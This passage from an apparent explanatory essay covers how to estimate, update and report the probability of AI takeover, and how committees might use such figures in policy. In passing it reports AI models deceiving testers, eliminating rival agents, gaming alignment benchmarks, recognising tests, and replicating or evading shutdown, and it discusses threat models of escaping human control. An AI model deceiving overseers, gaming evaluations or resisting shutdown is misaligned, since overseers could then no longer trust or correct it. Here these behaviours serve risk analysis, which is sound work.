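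The same rule limits the chance anyone can give to a large rise in their estimate. Someone at 5% can't give more than a 10% chance to being at 50% later, because 10% of 50% already accounts for the full 5%. In general, the chance that an estimate will grow *x*-fold can be at most 1 in *x*. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%. Likewise, a pessimist at 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

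Carlsmith applied this to his own estimate of 5%, or 8% if advanced AI was built in time. He realised that he expected to be more frightened than those numbers implied when he faced such systems, so the 5% had been too low.

Expecting to be more afraid later isn't always a reason to raise an estimate now. A person with a phobia of flying knows they will feel doomed on the plane, but shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash beforehand. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because his future self will have seen much more evidence, but he calls this a judgement call. He would also trust a future self who encountered advanced AI and felt relieved.

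A predictable rise in worry isn't always a mistake. In an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and one waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. When the passengers get that far and see no sign, they know there is a waterfall, and the risk rises to 10%. They could have predicted that this would probably happen. Similarly, if sufficiently capable AI arrives before 2037, that alone should raise the engineer's estimate from 22% to at most 26%. If her estimate rises to 50%, she has either learned something else or underestimated the risk beforehand.

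### Signs that no model is behind the number

An estimate should also move only a limited amount in total. Kwa calculates in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that a belief moving in one-point steps from 50% would take about 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. More generally, the squares of all the changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. For the engineer this is 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17, which allows about 17 swings of ten points. If her estimate swings by ten points every month, it will move as much in a year and a half as it should in ten years, so most of that movement is probably noise.

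An estimate that hardly moves is harder to judge. Critics of Kwa's argument replied that if the only evidence of a takeover were the takeover itself, the estimate should fall very slowly until the question was settled. That assumption seems too extreme for AI, since researchers keep publishing relevant tests, but a steady estimate doesn't by itself prove that the forecaster has neglected the evidence.

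Other signs are more telling:

- The number doesn't move when something happens that its holder had called important. They may have a good reason, such as reassuring news in the same month, but they should be able to name it.
- It jumps on news that they had said wouldn't matter. The Riemann proof is a good test for anyone who gave the same answers as the participants in 2023.
- It stays the same when the question changes from extinction to takeover, or from 2037 to 2100.
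- They can't say which input they would change to get half the number, or twice the number.
- Only bad news counts. Carlsmith once overheard someone say they would accept evidence for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort.
- Two of their methods differ enormously and they haven't looked for the reason. One sceptic in the 2023 project found that answering Carlsmith's questions step by step gave about a hundredth of the figure they had been stating. They halved the stated figure.

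To make the first two signs easier to spot, the engineer writes down today's estimate and how each answer to the METR question would change it. She thinks a yes by the end of 2030 is 80% likely if a takeover is coming before 2037 and 40% likely if not. Starting from 22%, she should move to 36% after a yes and to about 9% after a no. She may have better reasons for a different number by then, but she will have to explain the change.

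## Stating the number and using it in decisions

Suppose a committee is considering a bill to delay the training of more capable AI systems, and a legislator's adviser asks the engineer how likely an AI takeover is. The engineer can give her estimate of 22% and explain how she reached it. But some people who study AI policy think the committee shouldn't use figures like hers at all.

### The case against using such figures in policy

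Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known version of this case in their essay in AI as Normal Technology. They address policymakers and don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They argue that a government owes a justification to the people it restricts, unlike a tipster, who can give odds for a horse race without explaining them because nobody has to bet. In their view, a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden some people and companies much more than others.

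Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count past cases, which they rule out for AI. Another is to deduce the probability from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody understands AI well enough to deduce a probability this way. Some forecasters estimate when AI will match humans by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption tenuous, and it gives no information about whether people would lose control.

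That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which these critics call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The critics thought the participants' written explanations were no better grounded than anyone else's speculation. One idea was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident.

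Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions can't show who is right about tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for a standard accuracy score to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. This seems to overstate the difficulty. Someone who checked only the 1% forecasts from the forecaster who stops at 1% would find, after a few thousand of them, that the events happened half as often as predicted. But even a perfect record on thousands of unlikely election results and storms would be weak evidence of skill at judging AI takeover.

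Policymakers may misread experts' probability estimates. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They suspect that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

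They object only to using forecasts of existential risk in public policy. They accept such forecasting as research and concede that the results may help companies and other private decision-makers. They also support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar complaint. It argues that if a probability of doom is a rough heuristic, people should stop using it in expected value calculations. If it is a serious input to policy, it should meet the standards for one. Those standards include being open to disproof by evidence, but someone who says 30% can claim to have been right whatever happens.

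### Uncertainty in both directions

If nobody knows how large the risk is, we can't assume it is small enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of such estimates, but they advise governments against restricting AI development and expect restrictions to increase existential risk. This expectation is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation, so the committee could reasonably ask them for the same kind of evidence that they ask of others.

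They would answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a good principle when the people taking a risk are the ones who would suffer from it. But AI developers would expose everyone else to the risk of a takeover, and most of those people haven't agreed to it. A government therefore also owes the public an explanation if it decides not to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and would help even if the risk were negligible. It makes sense to adopt those first, but adopting only those would exclude a measure that costs a little if the risk is one in 10,000 and saves millions of lives if it is 10%. Whoever decides on that measure has to judge which figure is closer to the truth.

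Someone who refuses to state a number still makes that judgement. Two members of the committee might both call the risk "significant", one meaning 2% and the other 30%, and not understand why they disagree about the bill. Carlsmith thinks even rough figures make disagreement more productive. His exchange with Soares supports this, since comparing their numbers showed where they disagreed most, but it isn't evidence that either man's numbers were accurate.

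### A break-even probability

The engineer can help the committee without persuading anyone of her 22%. She can work out how high the risk would have to be for the delay to be worthwhile. If a precaution costs *C*, a disaster would cost *L*, and the precaution removes a fraction *r* of the risk, the break-even probability is

*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*).

About 60 million people die each year. She supposes that the delayed AI would have prevented one in ten of these deaths, so a one-year delay would lead to 6 million deaths. She also supposes that a takeover would kill half of the world's 8 billion people, and that the delay would reduce the risk of one by 5% of its current value, for example from 20% to 19%. The break-even probability is 6 million / (0.05 × 4 billion), or 3%. A legislator who accepts these assumptions and votes against the delay purely to save lives is acting as though the risk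 is below 3%, even if they refuse to name a number.

The table shows how the break-even probability depends on the two most doubtful assumptions.

| Share of the risk that a one-year delay removes | If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | If AI would prevent half of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 75% |
| 5% | 3% | 15% |
| 20% | 0.75% | 3.75% |

She has to compare these figures with the risk over the whole period the delay would affect, which may extend past 2037. Even so, they show when precision matters. If the break-even probability is 3%, someone who puts the risk at 4% and someone who puts it at 22% should both support the delay, so resolving their disagreement wouldn't change the vote. If it is 15%, only the second should support the delay, so the right vote depends on whose estimate is better.

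The effect of the delay matters as much as the risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions make a catastrophe more likely, *r* is negative. No probability would then justify the delay, and a higher one would make the delay a worse idea. The committee may therefore learn more by asking witnesses what a delay would achieve than by asking for their P(doom).

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this sort of reasoning for pandemics. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they cite a 2019 report warning that a pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world's economy. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At $2 per person, preparing the whole world would have cost about $15 billion a year, and 5% of the world economy was then about $4.4 trillion. Preparation that halved the damage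 would pay for itself if the yearly chance of such a pandemic was above 0.7%, even ignoring the deaths. The same formula works for AI, but there is no history of takeovers to compare the resulting threshold with, as there is for pandemics.

The Cosmos Institute points out that governments fund pandemic preparedness without one agreed probability. The example isn't very encouraging, though. Narayanan and Kapoor describe at least 11 high-level panels since 2009 whose recommendations governments mostly did not carry out.

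The value of *L* can also determine the decision by itself. The engineer counted only people alive today. If she added a trillion future people who would never be born if AI took over, the break-even probability would fall from 3% to about 1 in 8,000, and almost any estimate of the risk would justify the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God is to exist. Some philosophers would defend counting future people, but anyone who does so should tell the committee, because the decision then depends mostly on that ethical assumption.

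### Do 2% and 17% call for the same policy?

Some people argue that it hardly matters whether the chance of human extinction is 2% or 17%, because in either case governments should try to reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. The same arithmetic can test this. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people, so a one-year delay that removes 5% of the risk would save 8 million lives in expectation if the risk is 2%, and 68 million if it is 17%. Both exceed the 6 million lives that would be lost because of the delay.

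Now suppose the bill proposes a five-year delay, which would lead to 30 million deaths and remove 10% of the risk. The reduction in risk would save 16 million lives in expectation if the probability of takeover is 2%, and 136 million if it is 17%. So the person whose estimate is 2% should oppose the bill, and the person whose estimate is 17% should support it.

So the argument holds only for precautions that involve little sacrifice, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents. People who share the aim of making extinction extremely unlikely can still disagree about how much to give up to achieve it.

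### What a single figure hides

Some people who worry about AI risk also object to P(doom). In the discussion under *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, one commenter complains that the figure isn't conditional on anything people do about the risk. It can make the chance of disaster sound fixed, when strict international rules might greatly reduce it.

A low figure can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that governments will regulate AI strictly, and puts the risk at 2% if they do and 32% if they don't. Her overall figure is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32%, or 5%. If a minister hears "5%" and cancels the regulation as unnecessary, the forecaster's estimate of the risk rises to 32%. Her forecast was reasonable, but the minister needed the two conditional figures to decide about regulation.

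The engineer can get such figures from her diagram, which gives 34% if nobody deliberately slows AI progress and 23% if a slowdown prevents a fast world. Combining each with the panel's 4%, as before, gives 24% and 17%. The 17% applies only if a law causes the slowdown, because a voluntary slowdown could be a sign that control is hard.

An unconditional probability is still useful to someone who can't influence the outcome, such as an insurer deciding what to cover. A legislature can change the conditions, so it is much better served by comparing the probability under different policies.

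### Ranges and sets of probabilities

The adviser might prefer to tell the committee that the risk is "between 1% and 20%". This can mean two things. It may describe a spread of possible values, some more likely than others, like the results of a Monte Carlo simulation. If so, the committee can compare the average of those values with the break-even probability.

Or the adviser may mean that the evidence doesn't favour any value in the range over the others. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. The Cosmos Institute places AI catastrophe firmly under uncertainty. For such cases, philosophers and statisticians have developed imprecise probability, which represents a person's opinion as a set of credences instead of one, without assigning them weights. This is more honest than inventing a number, and it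 can still settle some decisions. If the set runs from 1% to 20%, every credence in it justifies a precaution that breaks even at 0.75% and rules out one that breaks even at 75%.

When the break-even probability is 3%, however, some credences in the set favour the delay and others oppose it, so the adviser needs a further rule. One cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Here it would favour the delay, because only the 20% end of the range would count, so the decision would depend on the most alarming value that the adviser was willing to include. Averaging the credences would prevent this, but it would bring back the single number that the adviser was trying to avoid.

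If an adviser may make either choice whenever the credences in their set disagree, a series of permitted choices can be foolish. The philosopher Adam Elga showed this with a pair of bets. In a version about AI, the adviser loses $100 on the first bet if METR finds by 2030 that AI can replicate and evade shutdown, and wins $150 otherwise. The adviser wins $150 on the second if METR finds this, and loses $100 otherwise. Taking both bets guarantees a $50 gain. The first is favourable if the probability is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%, so anyone with a single credence would accept at least one. An adviser whose credences run from 10% to 80% could refuse each in turn and miss the guaranteed $50.

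Defenders of imprecise probability can reply that a sensible person who knows both bets are coming will consider them together. Governments often can't do this. One committee could pay for an emergency system to shut down rogue AI, and its successor could dismiss the staff who run it. Both decisions could be permissible under the same set of credences.

Very wide sets also make it hard to learn. Suppose new evidence is twice as likely if a takeover is coming as if it isn't. A set from 1% to 20% moves to one from 2% to 33%. But someone who literally means "it could be anything" admits every value strictly between 0% and 100%, and will still admit all of them after seeing any evidence, so they can't learn from experience.

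### A written assessment that others can review

The committee could ask an AI company to argue in writing that its systems are safe enough, and ask outsiders to check the argument, instead of asking for a probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example. It is 186 pages long and covers three kinds of threat, of which misalignment gets the most formal treatment, according to *making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026).

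Anthropic divides the misalignment argument into eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

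A reviewer can accept a report's conclusion but not its reasoning, and a percentage alone would hide that disagreement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, giving as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

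For a legislator, that difference matters more than the agreement, because good training might keep models safe as they improve, but any safety that comes from their limited capabilities will disappear as those limits do.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

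In November, METR did a second review, with much more access, of the risks from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Both reviews gave readers something specific to follow up, which a statement that the risk was 1% would not have done.

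Written assessments don't remove the need for numbers, because words such as "low" are as ambiguous as "doom". Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after tests in which a model deceived people and shut down rival AI agents, according to ITmedia's Japanese-language report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. A reader can't tell from the labels whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or whether "low" is below the committee's break-even probability.

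A deeper problem is that reviewers have no agreed standards to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against discussing audits before there is much to audit. Nobody has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment benchmarks may have learned to game them in training. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that others can develop standards, instead of relying on the private judgement of a few evaluators. Until then, a review like METR's is better evidence than a company's unreviewed claims, but it still depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement.

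### How to report an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and the evidence they considered, so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough. The engineer can write this explanation on one page.

| Item | The engineer's entry |
|---|---|
| Event | AI systems pursuing goals that people did not knowingly give them hold power over the world's major decisions, and a determined joint attempt by the United States and China to shut them down would fail |
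| Date | Before 1 January 2037 |
| Conditions | 22% with the responses she expects from governments and companies; 24% if nobody deliberately slows AI progress; 17% if a law slows it enough to prevent a fast world |
| Method | Two-thirds weight on her causal diagram (31%) and one-third on a figure converted from an expert panel's forecasts (4%); most of the diagram's inputs are her own guesses |
| Range | 13% to 32%, from changing one input at a time; this doesn't allow for mistakes in the diagram itself |
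| What would change it | If METR or a similar group finds by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild, about 36%; if not, about 9%. If other companies' systems could contain a rogue one half the time, 13% |

The adviser may have room for only two sentences in the briefing. In that case the method can go in an appendix, but the event, date, conditions and range should stay with the number:

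> One forecaster puts the chance that AI systems irreversibly take control from humans before 2037 at about 22%, given the government action she expects, and could defend anything from 13% to 32%. She thinks the chance would be about 17% under a law that prevented very fast AI progress, and 24% if nobody slowed down.
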